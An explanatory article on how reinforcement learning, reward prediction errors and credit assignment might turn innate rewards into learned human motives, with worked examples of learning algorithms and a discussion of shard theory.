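# How innate reward could produce learned human motives: credit assignment and reinforcement learning

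## What the account claims and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. After a learner acts, an internal signal registers how well things went and makes that action more or less likely next time. Psychologists first described the process in animals, engineers later built it into machines, and neuroscientists have since found brain activity that resembles the quantities in the engineers' algorithms. One hypothesis, drawing on all three fields, is that people acquire most of their motives this way, including motives that look nothing like hunger or pain.

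The hypothesis addresses how people could come to want things that genes seem unable to specify directly. Genes can build a detector for sugar on the tongue or tissue damage in a finger, because sugar and burns were much the same for all of a person's ancestors. But people also want justice, a career in hospital administration, or the respect of a particular friend, and it is hard to see how genes could build a circuit for hospital administration. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of a scientist who feels ashamed after blundering in front of a colleague whose work is admired. Shame is an old feeling, but its trigger here is the concept "important scientist", which the brain had to learn and which is encoded in different neurons from one person to the next. Something has to connect a small set of inborn signals to an open-ended set of learned concepts. On the reinforcement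 learning account, the process that determines what a reward strengthens makes most of this connection, over a great many rewards.

### The vocabulary

Writers on this subject define "reward" and "value" differently, and some of their disagreements are only about definitions. The example of someone cooking dinner for friends can illustrate all the terms.

A *reward signal* is a signal inside the learner that changes what it has learned. When the cook tastes the sauce, the reward signal is whatever happens in her brain that makes her last few steps more likely to recur. If she touches the hot pan, the signal makes them less likely. The sugar in the sauce and a guest's praise are things in the world that may cause a reward signal, but they are not the signal itself. This distinction leaves open what a person wants, which might be the praise, the inner signal, or something else that tends to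 come along with them.

An *innate drive* is an inborn circuit that issues reward signals without having to learn when to do so. With hunger, for example, the same bread triggers a strong signal before dinner and a weak one afterwards, an adjustment the cook's brain didn't have to learn. Besides food and warmth, the candidates in the Asterisk essay include play, exploration, social bonding and mimicry. *Motive* is a broader term for anything that moves a person to act, whether inborn or learned, so it includes both hunger and the wish to be known as a good host.

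A *value estimate* is the learner's running prediction of the reward that will follow a situation or an action. For example, the smell of frying onions raises a cook's expectation of reward, even though the smell itself provides no food. Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology*, distinguish the estimated value of a situation ("I am in a kitchen that smells of onions") from that of an action within it ("add the wine now"), and review evidence that brains carry signals of both.

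The *reward prediction error* is the difference between the reward received or now expected and the reward expected a moment before. If a sauce tastes better than the cook expected, the error is positive. If it tastes exactly as good as she expected, the error is zero, however delicious the sauce is. A smell of burning produces a negative error before anyone has eaten anything, because it lowers the reward she expects.

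A *policy* is the rule a learner uses to pick an action in each situation. A cook who salts the water when it boils is following part of a policy, even if the cook has never put it into words. Some learning algorithms adjust the policy directly and never store a value estimate.

*Credit assignment* is working out which earlier events, thoughts or actions to strengthen or weaken after a reward. A cook who spends two hours on a dinner and hears the verdict only at the end, for example, has to work out which of the many things she did to repeat. The problem is *temporal* when the candidates are spread over time, like the choice of fishmonger, the marinade and the extra five minutes in the oven. It is *structural* when the candidates are present together, as when a guest loves a mouthful that contains lemon, butter and dill. *Information uncertainty influences learning strategy from sequentially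 delayed rewards* (Maulhardt, Solway and Charpentier, 2026) also uses a dinner as an illustration. A guest who praises the seasoning tells the cook where the credit belongs, whereas a guest who only says it was a great dinner leaves nearly every candidate open. Credit can also go to something that did not cause the reward, so the cook may grow fond of the apron she was wearing.

One mechanism that could assign credit across a delay is an *eligibility trace*, a fading mark on recently active connections that lets a later reward signal change them.

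A choice is *model-free* when it comes from stored value estimates or habits, with no prediction of what the action will lead to. For example, a cook who moved her spoons a week ago may still open the drawer where they used to be. A choice is *model-based* when the person predicts what each action would lead to and compares the results, as when the cook leaves the fish in the fridge because cooking it now would make it dry by the time the last guest arrives. Both terms describe how she chooses and leave open what she ultimately wants, since a person can plan very carefully to satisfy a simple appetite.

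An *end* is something a person wants for itself, and a *means* is something the person wants only for what it leads to. Suppose someone starts cooking to have company and ten years later makes an elaborate meal alone. Cooking may have become an end, or it may still be a means to some reward that an observer has overlooked, such as the taste of the food. If the company, the praise and the food all lost their appeal and the person, knowing this, kept cooking, that would be evidence that cooking had become an end. An observer would still have to rule out habit, which can keep an action going after the person has stopped wanting anything from it.

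### The minimum anatomy

The hypothalamus is a small structure at the base of the brain, and the brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord. Together they contain many of the inborn circuits for hunger, thirst, temperature, pain and mating. They also process sensory information themselves. The Asterisk essay describes the superior colliculus, part of the upper brainstem, as a mostly innate visual system that detects motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing the scene. The essay presents a model by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who groups these regions together as the part of the brain that steers learning, separate from the larger part that learns.

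Some neurons in the midbrain, the top of the brainstem, release the chemical dopamine. Their activity resembles a reward prediction error, according to the studies that Subramanian and colleagues review, though similar signals also appear in several other places.

Many of those dopamine neurons send their fibres to the striatum, a large structure deep in the forebrain that also receives input from most of the cortex. Researchers believe the brain stores and updates its value estimates for actions in the connections from cortical neurons to striatal ones. The dopamine fibres end at these same connections, so a prediction error can arrive where the estimate needs changing.

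The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, learns the world model, which covers concepts, places, other people and what is likely to happen next. One region of it, the orbitofrontal cortex behind the eyes, seems to matter for credit assignment in particular. Subramanian and colleagues cite experiments in which animals had to notice when the rewarding and unrewarding options were switched. Animals with damage to this region had trouble crediting the reward to the right option.

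In the simplest version, the parts form a loop. The cortex represents a situation and some possible actions, and the striatum helps select one. The hypothalamus and brainstem register the outcome as good or bad. Dopamine neurons signal how far the outcome departs from expectation, and the recently active connections change. This version is probably too simple, because a standard algorithm has a single number as its reward, while a brain may have several signals that drive different kinds of learning. Subramanian and colleagues describe an experiment in which strobe flashes taught songbirds to avoid a place but didn't affect their singing, while bursts of noise changed their singing but not where they went.

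### A short history

Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, stated the basic principle in 1911 and called it the law of effect. An animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction closely follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. In the 1940s, Clark Hull built a general theory of behaviour on this law, in which reinforcement came from the easing of a bodily need. B. F. Skinner largely rejected explanations based on inner states and developed experimental methods in which animals pressed levers or pecked at keys for food. Psychologists in this tradition also studied *conditioned reinforcers*, such as a click or a light that a rat will work for only after repeated pairings with food.

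The central difficulty is known in computer science as the credit-assignment problem, a name Minsky (1961) gave it in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose a won game of chess rests on a million internal decisions. A machine could give each decision a millionth of the credit, but Minsky argued that this works only if the decisions are nearly independent of one another, and that machines with such independent decisions are weak problem-solvers. He gave the example of a program that tried to write other programs and credited single instructions whenever a whole program succeeded. It learned to solve some very simple problems, but about a thousand times more slowly than pure chance would have.

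The paper also describes a design for machines that is close to the present account of human motives. Minsky proposed adding a unit that learns which events tend to come before reward and then issues its own reward signals when those events occur. A machine with such a unit could give itself partial rewards on the way to a distant goal, and might eventually work without its trainer. Minsky also saw a danger that the machine's values might drift into something that no longer served it.

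Psychologists had come to think that surprise drives learning. In a model that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, an animal learns only to the extent that what happens differs from what it predicted. But the model treats each trial as a single unit, so it cannot explain how a light that predicts a tone that predicts food comes to matter to the animal. *Temporal-difference learning* can explain this because it compares each prediction with the one just before it, so a change in expectation can produce learning before any food arrives. Arthur Samuel had used a version of the method in a checkers program as early as 1959, and Richard Sutton gave it its first theoretical formulation in the 1980s. In the 1990s computational neuroscientists proposed that the firing of dopamine neurons carries much the same error signal, which gave psychologists, engineers and biologists a common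 set of quantities to debate.

Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, took up the account from about 2021, when Byrnes was developing his model of the brain in online essays. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series that began that July, proposed that human values consist of many context-dependent influences on decisions, which past rewards have strengthened. Introducing an interview with Quintin Pope, the host of the podcast AXRP (2023) described shard theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common.

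Pope and Turner's interest is practical, because an engineer who trains a system with rewards chooses the rewards but does not directly choose what the system will end up pursuing. People are the one known case in which something like reward training produced a general intelligence that cares about things in the world, such as its children or the truth. Their series opens with a plainer example, diamonds. Some people care about actual diamonds, so something must have caused them to, even if nobody can yet explain how. When someone only imagines a machine that cares about diamonds, there is no guarantee that any process could produce it.

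Neuroscientists have made related proposals. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) suggests trying to infer the brain's reward functions from data, among other research directions. The paper recommends copying only selected properties of the brain, since humans also wage war and favour their own group.

### The account in four links

The full account is a chain of separate claims. An example in *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), can illustrate each claim. The example begins when a person sees a friend smile.

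1. **Inborn circuits issue reward.** The sight of the smile leads to a reward signal, by way of circuits that no one had to train to treat friendly faces as good.
2. **Reward strengthens whatever credit assignment marks.** The signal acts on the thoughts and actions that led up to the smile, such as the decision to visit the friend or the joke the person told.
3. **What reward has strengthened can become an end.** After enough such episodes the person wants the friend's company for itself, where at first it was only a route to something else.
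4. **A world model, language and repetition turn simple motives into complex ones that depend on context.** The wish for company grows into something the person would call loyalty. It is strong when the friend is nearby or in trouble and nearly silent during a tax return, and it can extend to defending the friend in a meeting that the friend will never hear about.

A person can accept some of the links and reject others. Someone might agree that rewards shape habits and value estimates but reject the third link, holding that everything learned remains a means to a few inborn ends. Someone else might think that the inborn circuits specify far more than smiles and sugar, leaving less for learning to explain. All four links could also be true of some motives, such as a taste for cooking, while most of what people want comes from imitation, reasoning or, more directly, the genes.

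## Formal models of how reward reaches earlier events

A friend's smile at the door can strengthen a decision made an hour earlier to get on the bus, but only if some mechanism connects the smile to that decision. Temporal-difference learning does this without storing a record of the hour. At each moment, the learner corrects only its estimate of future reward for the moment before. Over repeated visits, these corrections reach earlier and earlier moments.

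### Correcting one step at a time

The value of a situation is the reward that will follow it on average, with later rewards counting for less. Let r₁, r₂, r₃ be the rewards on the next steps, and let γ (gamma), the discount, be a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. Then, on average,

V(now) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Everything after the first term is γ times the same kind of sum, begun one step later. So the equation shortens to

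V(now) = r₁ + γV(next)

This holds only if the values are right. For a learner with wrong estimates the two sides disagree, and the disagreement is the reward prediction error, δ (delta):

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The learner then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one. The learning rate, α (alpha), sets how far:

V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

Suppose a woman gets on the bus (A), rings her friend's bell (B) and hears footsteps behind the door (C). Then the friend smiles, which gives a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and the value estimates for A, B and C all start at 0.

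On the first visit, the steps from A to B and from B to C bring no reward and all the estimates are 0, so both errors are 0. When the smile comes, the error is 1 − 0 = 1, and C rises to 0.5. On the second visit the footsteps already have some value, so their arrival produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and B rises to 0.225 before the door has opened. The smile then raises C to 0.75. On the third visit the bus gains value too, and the estimates for A, B and C become about 0.10, 0.45 and 0.875. With enough visits they settle at 0.81, 0.9 and 1. At those values every error is 0, so the estimates stop changing.

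If the friend then moves away and a stranger answers the door, the estimates fall again. C falls from 1 to 0.5 on the first disappointing visit, B starts falling on the second, and A on the third. They fall because they were only predictions of a smile. So this algorithm can make a person keen to catch a bus, but only as a means to the smile.

The method is also slow. Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, simulated a learner that found a morsel of food on 30% of trials and received the benefit of digesting it about ten steps later. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate at the starting point rose slowly and fluctuated from trial to trial. A higher learning rate would have made it rise faster but fluctuate more.

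### Marking the recent past

An eligibility trace speeds things up by letting one error correct several estimates at once. Each situation gets a mark of 1 when it occurs, and at every later step the mark shrinks by the factor γλ, where λ (lambda) is the trace's own decay. The learner multiplies each correction by the mark that remains:

V(any earlier situation) ← V + α × δ × its mark

With λ at 0.8, each mark shrinks to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of its value at every step. When the friend smiles on the first visit, C has a mark of 1, B has 0.72 and A has about 0.52. The error is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5, so the estimates rise at once to 0.26 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.5 for C. The table shows both versions over three visits, with the marks cleared between visits.

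| Visit | A, no trace | B, no trace | C, no trace | A, trace | B, trace | C, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.259 | 0.360 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.750 | 0.454 | 0.585 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.450 | 0.875 | 0.587 | 0.720 | 0.875 |

Both versions end up at the same limits. But the trace marks whatever happened recently, whether or not it mattered. If the visitor hummed a tune on the doorstep, the tune gets credit too, until visits without humming correct the error. Dayan therefore doubts that traces alone could bridge a gap as long as the one between eating and digesting.

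After ten steps of delay, a mark shrinks to 0.72¹⁰, or about 4% of its original size, so a distant reward alone would do little to strengthen the action that led to it. The two mechanisms can work together to bridge the delay. Cesarano (2026), in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a theoretical paper on teaching methods for autistic learners, points out that the delay that matters runs from the action to the first signal that reliably predicts reward. Praise or a token can be such a signal once the learner has learned to value it. If the friend replies "can't wait!" one step after the visitor proposes the visit, the proposal still carries 72% of its mark. Exam results and teachers' approval could similarly reward someone training for a career, years before the career itself pays anything.

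### Dividing credit among things present together

Suppose the friend has a dog, and the two always come to the door together. The Rescorla-Wagner rule divides credit among simultaneous cues like these. Every cue present learns from the same error, which is the reward minus the sum of what all the cues predicted:

change in V(cue) = α × (reward − sum of V over all cues present)

With a learning rate of 0.2, friend and dog each gain 0.2 on the first visit. Together they now predict 0.4, so the error on the second visit is 0.6 and each gains 0.12. After the third visit each has a value of 0.39, and both eventually settle at 0.5. If one cue is more noticeable and its value changes three times as fast, they settle at 0.75 and 0.25. In both cases the combined prediction is correct, but the split doesn't show which of the two caused the pleasure.

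Now suppose the friend got the dog late, after her own value had already reached 1. The dog's first gain is 0.2 × (1 − (1 + 0)) = 0, and every later gain is also 0. Psychologists call this *blocking*. The encyclopedia entry *Kamin's Blocking Effect* credits the original explanation to Kamin (1968, 1969). In that explanation, if one stimulus already predicts the outcome fully, a new stimulus adds no information, so the outcome does not trigger learning about it. The timing of the new stimulus makes no difference.

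Blocking implies that what people come to want depends on the order of their experiences as well as the number of rewards. Two people could have the same friend, the same dog and the same number of happy afternoons, but the one who met the friend first would not have learned to value the dog, while the one who met both on the same day would have.

The context can also compete for credit. According to Cesarano, if the rule treats the context as another cue, then under certain conditions the strength of a response settles at the probability of the outcome with the response minus the probability of the outcome without the response. If the friend smiles on 80% of visits with a joke and on 30% of visits without one, the strength of joking settles at 0.5. If she smiles on 80% of visits either way, it settles at 0, no matter how many smiles have followed jokes.

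The rule captures many, but not all, aspects of classical conditioning, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reinforcement Learning*. Some rival theories give attention a larger role. In the version Cesarano writes out, the learning rate rises after large errors in either direction and falls when outcomes become predictable. This can produce learning that a fixed rate would not, so two theories can both predict blocking but differ on when it should fail.

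### Strengthening actions directly

A learner can also do without value estimates and adjust its policy directly. Let the policy give each action a probability π(action) that depends on a set of weights. After the learner acts and receives a total reward R, the policy-gradient update is

change in weights = α × (R − b) × gradient of log π(action taken)

The gradient is the direction to nudge each weight to make the action just taken more likely. The baseline, b, is usually the reward the learner expected. A larger reward than expected makes the learner more likely to repeat the action, and a smaller one makes it less likely to.

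In the simplest policy, an action's pull is the sum of the weights of its features, and actions with more pull are more likely. The gradient for each feature is the amount of that feature in the chosen action minus the average amount across all available actions, with each action weighted by its probability.

Suppose she can either visit or stay at home. Visiting has two features, the friend and the dog, and staying at home has neither. All weights start at 0, so the probability of a visit is 0.5. The baseline is 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. She visits and receives a reward of 1, so each feature's weight increases by 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and the probability of visiting rises to 0.62. After a second rewarded visit, both weights are about 0.44.

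If two features are present in the same amount in every situation and every action, the last factor in the update is the same for both, so their weights always change by the same amount. This is why the friend and the dog get the same credit here. The difference between their weights never changes, however many rewards the learner receives. When the friend moves into a flat that doesn't allow dogs, the learner has equal weights for her company and the dog's, and no past reward could have made those weights differ. Artificial agents trained by reward have this problem in practice.

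When two features always appear together, something other than reward has to determine which gets more credit. Their weights might start out unequal, or one weight might change faster because the brain represents its feature more strongly. If genes make a human face more salient to an infant than a lampshade, the face will get more of the credit for reward, even in a nursery where the infant never sees one without the other. Innate circuits would then influence how credit is divided, as well as issuing the reward.

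The baseline affects whether a learned disposition can outlast its reward. If the smiles stop and the baseline is 0, the update after an unrewarded visit is α × (0 − 0) = 0, so the weights don't change and the visitor keeps visiting. If the baseline is 1 because she has come to expect a smile, the first unrewarded visit lowers both weights. The same family of algorithms can therefore produce dispositions that persist without reward and dispositions that fade, and the mathematics alone doesn't determine which kind people have.

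In a real brain, one burst of dopamine can reach a great many connections, so these updates also have to be limited to the right ones. González-Redondo, Garrido and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to do this in *Cholinergic modulation enables scalable action selection learning in a computational model*. In their simulated striatum, each action opens a 150-millisecond window for change, controlled by a second chemical, acetylcholine, in only the group of cells that belongs to that action. Reward then alters only connections that were active during the window. An earlier version without these local windows mixed up two stimuli that called for different actions. The new version learned which stimulus mattered with as many as eight irrelevant ones on display, though more distractors slowed its learning.

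### Where the reward term comes from

All of these updates take reward as given. An engineer can set the reward to 1 for each smile, but a brain needs some process that turns a state of the world or the body into a reward signal.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive it from the body's needs. Their model gives every regulated quantity, such as glucose or temperature, a set point. The drive, D, measures how far the whole body is from its set points. To calculate it, one raises each gap to a power n, adds the results and takes the m-th root. The reward from an outcome is the fall in drive that it brings about:

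r = D(before) − D(after)

If energy is the only need, with n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the gap between the energy level and its set point. Suppose the set point is 10, a man starts dinner with an energy level of 4, and each bowl of soup adds 2. The first bowl reduces the gap from 6 to 4 and the drive from 36 to 16, for a reward of 20. The second bowl gives a reward of 16 − 4 = 12, and the third gives 4. The fourth overshoots the set point and gives a reward of −4.

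Other needs also change the reward. If the man is thirsty too, with a gap of 6 for water, the first bowl (counting only its energy) is worth about 11.5 instead of 20. Keramati and Gutkin connect this to experiments in which one need suppresses the motivation to satisfy another, as when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

They also prove that a learner that maximizes this reward will keep its body as close as possible to the set points over time, if it discounts future rewards. Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, so a man who nearly starved and then recovered would earn the same total as one who ate regularly. Discounting makes early relief worth more than late relief, which favours the shortest path back to the set points.

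The model can also produce behaviour that seems to work against a need. Keramati and Gutkin simulate an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. In the simulation, the animals learn a warming response, even though it first moves the body away from its set point, because it prevents a larger departure later.

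A learner whose rewards vary with its needs should behave differently when its needs change, ideally without relearning everything. Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks with Motivation*, tested this with a simulated agent in four rooms that offered water, food, sleep and work. The reward in each room grew with the time since the agent's last visit, up to a maximum. Networks that received their current needs as an input learned to tour all four rooms when that earned the most reward. Touring was the best strategy in three quarters of the simulations, but only one of the 41 networks trained without that input learned it. A motive that depends on context may therefore need no new learning when the context changes, as long as the learner perceives the context.

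Set points don't obviously account for curiosity or play. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, took an evolutionary view of reward. They defined a good reward function as one that makes a particular learner score well on a separate measure of fitness across the environments it is likely to meet, and then searched for such a function.

Their first learner lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness counted only the steps on which the learner was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty learner couldn't eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave −0.05 when the learner was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty. It therefore penalized thirst, as did every function that beat the best fitness-based reward. The penalty worked only within a narrow range.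 If relief from thirst was too rewarding, the learner drank when it should have been eating.

In the second experiment, food was inside boxes that the learner had to open, and in one condition the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps. The best reward function rewarded opening boxes anyway. When food appeared, learners with that reward function were already skilled at getting it, while learners rewarded only for eating had to learn how from the beginning.

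These learners found opening boxes rewarding from the start, but an observer who met one late in life could easily think it had first learned to open boxes for food and only later come to value opening them for its own sake. Observers could make the same mistake about people, since a child's delight in taking things apart might be an innate reward that doesn't depend on any earlier meal or hug. The experiments were tiny, and Singh and colleagues used an exhaustive search, whereas evolution works through mutation and selection. The experiments do establish that the best reward for a learner with limited foresight can differ from what evolution selects for.

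### Taste as an advance on digestion

Food is the standard example of a primary reward, and in the simplest models the reward arrives with the taste. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, taste provides an estimate of how much the food will reduce the drive, and the learner immediately uses that estimate as its reward. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to work a key that delivered water to the mouth but showed no interest in a key that sent the same amount directly to the stomach, although both routes ended thirst equally well. Errors in the estimate would also explain why animals seek out saccharin, a sweetener with no calories.

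Dayan goes a step further and separates immediate liking from the reward itself. Liking, in his account, is a preliminary estimate of a food's long-run worth, and the gut later supplies the true figure. He adds liking to the prediction error as the change in a quantity φ (phi), which he leaves undiscounted:

δ = r + [φ(next) − φ(now)] + V(next) − V(now)

Because φ enters only as a difference, any amount it adds when it rises is subtracted when it falls back. Suppose a drink is very sweet, with φ at 2, and has no nutritional value. The first sip produces an error of +2, and the drink becomes attractive at once. When φ later falls back to 0 with no nutrition to offset the drop, the error is −2. Over repeated drinks, learning carries the negative error back to the sip, where it cancels the positive one.

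Dayan simulated how an animal would learn the value of three foods. A sweet food with no nutrition gained value quickly and then lost all of it. A nutritious food with no sweetness gained value slowly but ended with the highest value. When a food's sweetness matched its nutrition, learning was fast and the value needed no later correction. Dayan compares liking to a loan, because it gives a food value in advance that digestion must later justify. To his knowledge, nobody had run this experiment with animals, so the simulated results are predictions.

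Weber, Yee and colleagues (2025), in *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning*, most directly challenge the idea that taste is the primary reward in food. They argue that the signal that sustains reinforcement by food arises during digestion, below awareness, and reflects resources such as energy, nutrients and hydration. They place taste among the earlier "secondary and proxy rewards", which speed up learning but can't sustain it. *In defense of pleasure* (Sung and Small, 2025) likewise holds that animals learn the value of foods from the physiological benefit that follows, and that the pleasure of eating does not drive obesity. Dana Small co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent support for this view.

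*The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* defends the older view that the flavour of food rewards an action, while the gut only adjusts how rewarding that flavour will be next time. Its best evidence is that food placed directly in the stomach does not reinforce actions unless the volume is large, partly because each portion takes effect too slowly to reward any one action.

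The stomach experiments are evidence against a simple version of the digestive view, in which nutrients reward whatever the animal has just done. They are weaker evidence against the idea that digestion determines what flavours are worth in the long run, which both sides accept in some form. The remaining dispute is partly about which signal to call "primary", but it also matters for credit assignment. If the decisive signal comes many minutes after the meal, the brain has to work out which food caused it. Dayan cites experiments in which animals received pellets with and without nutrients less than two minutes apart and often credited the wrong one.

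One solution would be to reactivate the representation of the earlier event when the late signal arrives, so that no trace has to survive the delay. *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback* reports something like this for sickness. Signals of malaise reactivated amygdala cells that had responded to the new flavour in a recent meal, and the more strongly a cell was reactivated, the more its response to that flavour grew.

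The digestive view is consistent with the first link of the account, since an inborn circuit still produces the reward. But it weakens a common way of arguing about the other links. People often judge what rewards them by what feels good at the time. If that feeling only predicts a later signal that they can't perceive, a person who sincerely reports wanting something "for no further reason" may be unaware of the reason.

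### From a working model to a brain

When a simulation learns, it shows that its mechanism is sufficient for that learning. In chains like A, B and C, a learner can learn about the beginning from a single number that arrives at the end, without understanding how bus rides lead to smiles. This was reasonable to doubt before anyone had worked through such chains. The result answers an in-principle objection to the second link, at least in simple cases.

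Different mechanisms can be sufficient to explain the same learning. Dayan notes that leaving liking out of his model and starting the value estimates at φ is exactly equivalent to including φ as liking. Behaviour alone therefore couldn't distinguish an inborn pleasure in sweetness from an inborn expectation that sweet things will turn out well. The simulated striatum of González-Redondo and colleagues divides credit among stimuli without computing a reward prediction error, which is central to most of the other models. Cesarano likewise says that his equations describe what would have to be true of the underlying computation but don't show that teaching works through it.

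Experiments can distinguish between models that make different predictions. In older models, a hungry animal's reward grows in proportion to portion size. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, it peaks at the portion that just reaches the set point and declines for anything larger, so an experimenter could tell the models apart by offering larger and larger portions. The prediction error is harder to test through behaviour alone, because so many algorithms contain one. Testing it requires recording from the cells that are supposed to carry it and switching those cells on or off at the moment a reward is due.

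## Shard theory and the argument that reward shapes values without becoming the goal

A learner can get better at obtaining reward without wanting reward. Someone who has learned to catch the bus to visit a friend might want her friend's company, the friend's smile, or the burst of activity in her own brain that follows the smile. In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed that reward builds a person's motives, and that those motives are mostly about things in the world, such as the friend. In an interview on AXRP, Pope compared reward to a chisel, which shapes a system's values without being what the system values.

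### Three assumptions about the brain

The main essay of Pope and Turner's series, from September 2022, starts with three assumptions. The first is that the brain learns most of what is in the cortex from scratch. Genes lay out the large regions and set the rules of learning, but the local connections start close to random. The second is that the brain learns by *self-supervised prediction*. It constantly predicts what it will sense or think next and corrects itself when it is wrong, so it can build a world model without a teacher or reward. The third is that the brain also does reinforcement learning.

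Pope and Turner consider all three fairly mainstream. The argument depends most on the first, because if genes could wire finished motives into the cortex, reward would play a much smaller role in forming them.

Turner drew a further conclusion from it in a July 2022 essay on his website, TurnTrout. He begins with an engineer who wants a machine to value trees, and who plans to let it learn about the world and then have it count the trees it believes exist. But before training, the engineer can't know which parts of the network will represent trees, or how, so the counter can't be connected to them in advance. Turner thinks the same problem applies to the genome. The concept of death ends up in different neurons in different people, so genes can't specify a circuit that fires when someone thinks about death and then makes them afraid.

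The same reasoning would rule out inborn detectors for thoughts about one's family, for sunk costs, or for the belief that someone else has higher status. But it allows detectors that work directly from the senses, because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable places. Genes could connect a crude cute-face detector to those cells and have it trigger reward.

An innate circuit could still locate a learned concept if the concept formed in a predictable place. Edge detectors reliably develop in one visual region, and the concept of a person might reliably develop at some fixed position relative to them. Turner replies that people born blind develop a very different cortical layout, so a circuit wired to the usual location would miss the concept, yet blind people care about others. Pope argued similarly on AXRP that evolution can hardly have prepared the learning process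 for blindness or for life with a single hemisphere, yet people in both situations seem to him to have ordinary values.

Pope gave no measurements for this, and the example is also a problem for shard theory. He and Turner suggest that an inborn smile detector may supply some of the reward behind kindness. If so, someone who has never seen a smile should be less kind, unless voices and touch supply the missing reward. They may well do so, but then the smile detector explains less than it seemed to.

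Turner has become less sure of the argument. He first gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had found a way to detect thoughts about other people. After a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, he put the chance that genes can access several such mental events at 8%. He then lowered it to 3%, partly because of an old dispute about whether chicks' pecking is innate. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had thought it was, but later work traced it to movements the chick already makes inside the egg. In October 2024 Turner raised his estimate to 30%, because he thought genes might be able to do something in the cortex similar to *gradient routing*, a technique AI researchers had invented that directs chosen parts of what a network learns into a chosen region.

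Much also depends on what counts as specifying a motive. If an inborn reward for a warm voice leads almost every baby to care about people, readers may disagree about whether the genes specified the caring or only the reward. *The heritability of human values* (2022) raises an objection from behaviour genetics, which has found many values to be partly heritable. Turner's argument allows for genes to influence values but limits how they could do so. The limit applies to concepts in the cortex, so it leaves largely open how much inborn circuits elsewhere can do with sights, sounds and smells.

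### The baby and the juice pouch

Pope and Turner's main example of a motive built without such detectors is a baby who comes to like apple juice. Her inborn circuitry produces reward when sugar reaches her tongue. One day she flails, grabs a juice pouch and drinks from it. Credit assignment strengthens whatever in her brain led to the drink, which at this age is something like "if there is a pouch in front of me, grab it". This is little more than a reflex, and it does nothing when the pouch is out of sight.

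Meanwhile, her brain has been learning to predict. She learns that the pouch stays where it is when she looks away. Reward can now strengthen tendencies that use this knowledge, so she turns around when she knows the pouch is behind her.

Turning around is the beginning of a plan. The baby's brain has had a lot of practice predicting what her movements will do. Suppose she develops a tendency to make a movement when she predicts it will bring the pouch into view. This tendency leads to juice, so reward strengthens it, and several such tendencies in a row can take her across a room. On this account, reward also helps produce the ability to plan.

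By now, other rewards have built other tendencies in the baby, and a friendly adult is on the far side of the room. A baby who kept turning between the juice and the adult would get neither, so reward favours settling on one plan. Pope and Turner describe the choice between plans as "bidding". Each group of tendencies makes a plan more or less likely, depending on what the world model predicts the plan will bring, and the baby follows the plan with the most support.

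In shard theory, each such group, built up by similar past rewards, is a *shard*. The baby's juice shard includes the grabbing, the turning and the support for plans that end in juice. It is not a small agent inside her, since all her shards use the same world model.

Pope and Turner give no formula for bidding. The simplest version would be a weighted sum:

support for a plan = sum over shards of (how active the shard is now × how strongly it favours the predicted result)

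Suppose the juice shard favours juice with a strength of 3 and the adult shard favours company with a strength of 2. When both shards are fully active, the baby chooses juice, by 3 to 2. If the pouch is in a cupboard and the juice shard is only half active, she chooses company, by 2 to 1.5. Her choice changes with the situation, even though she would enjoy the juice just as much in both cases and her world model may predict this equally well. A learner that compared expected rewards would choose the same way both times, as long as the juice was equally easy to get.

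The lamprey, a parasitic fish, provides some biological precedent for this kind of competition. Neuroscientists have described regions of its forebrain that each promote one behaviour, such as mating or fleeing. The striatum then releases the behaviour with the strongest signal. But these regions compete over what to do now, so they aren't evidence for the competition over predicted futures that shard theory proposes.

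### Does the theory predict that motives depend on context?

In an example by the philosopher Peter Singer, a passer-by can save a child drowning in a pond, but only by ruining an expensive pair of shoes. Most people would wade in, but few would give the price of the shoes to save a child far away. Pope and Turner explain this difference by people's past rewards. People mostly learn to care for children face to face, by making them smile or helping them find their parents, so the resulting shard is most active when a child is in view and only weakly active when a person just knows that a child exists somewhere.

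Philosophers knew long before shard theory that people are readier to help nearby strangers than distant ones, and Pope and Turner speak of "retrodicting" this difference. An older explanation, that humans evolved in small groups and had no occasion to help distant strangers, fits equally well. Studying people with unusual childhoods could help distinguish the two explanations. If someone's early contact with other children was largely through a screen, shard theory implies that a distant child on a screen should move them more than it moves others, whereas an inborn preference for whoever is nearby implies no such difference. Pope and Turner don't report testing this.

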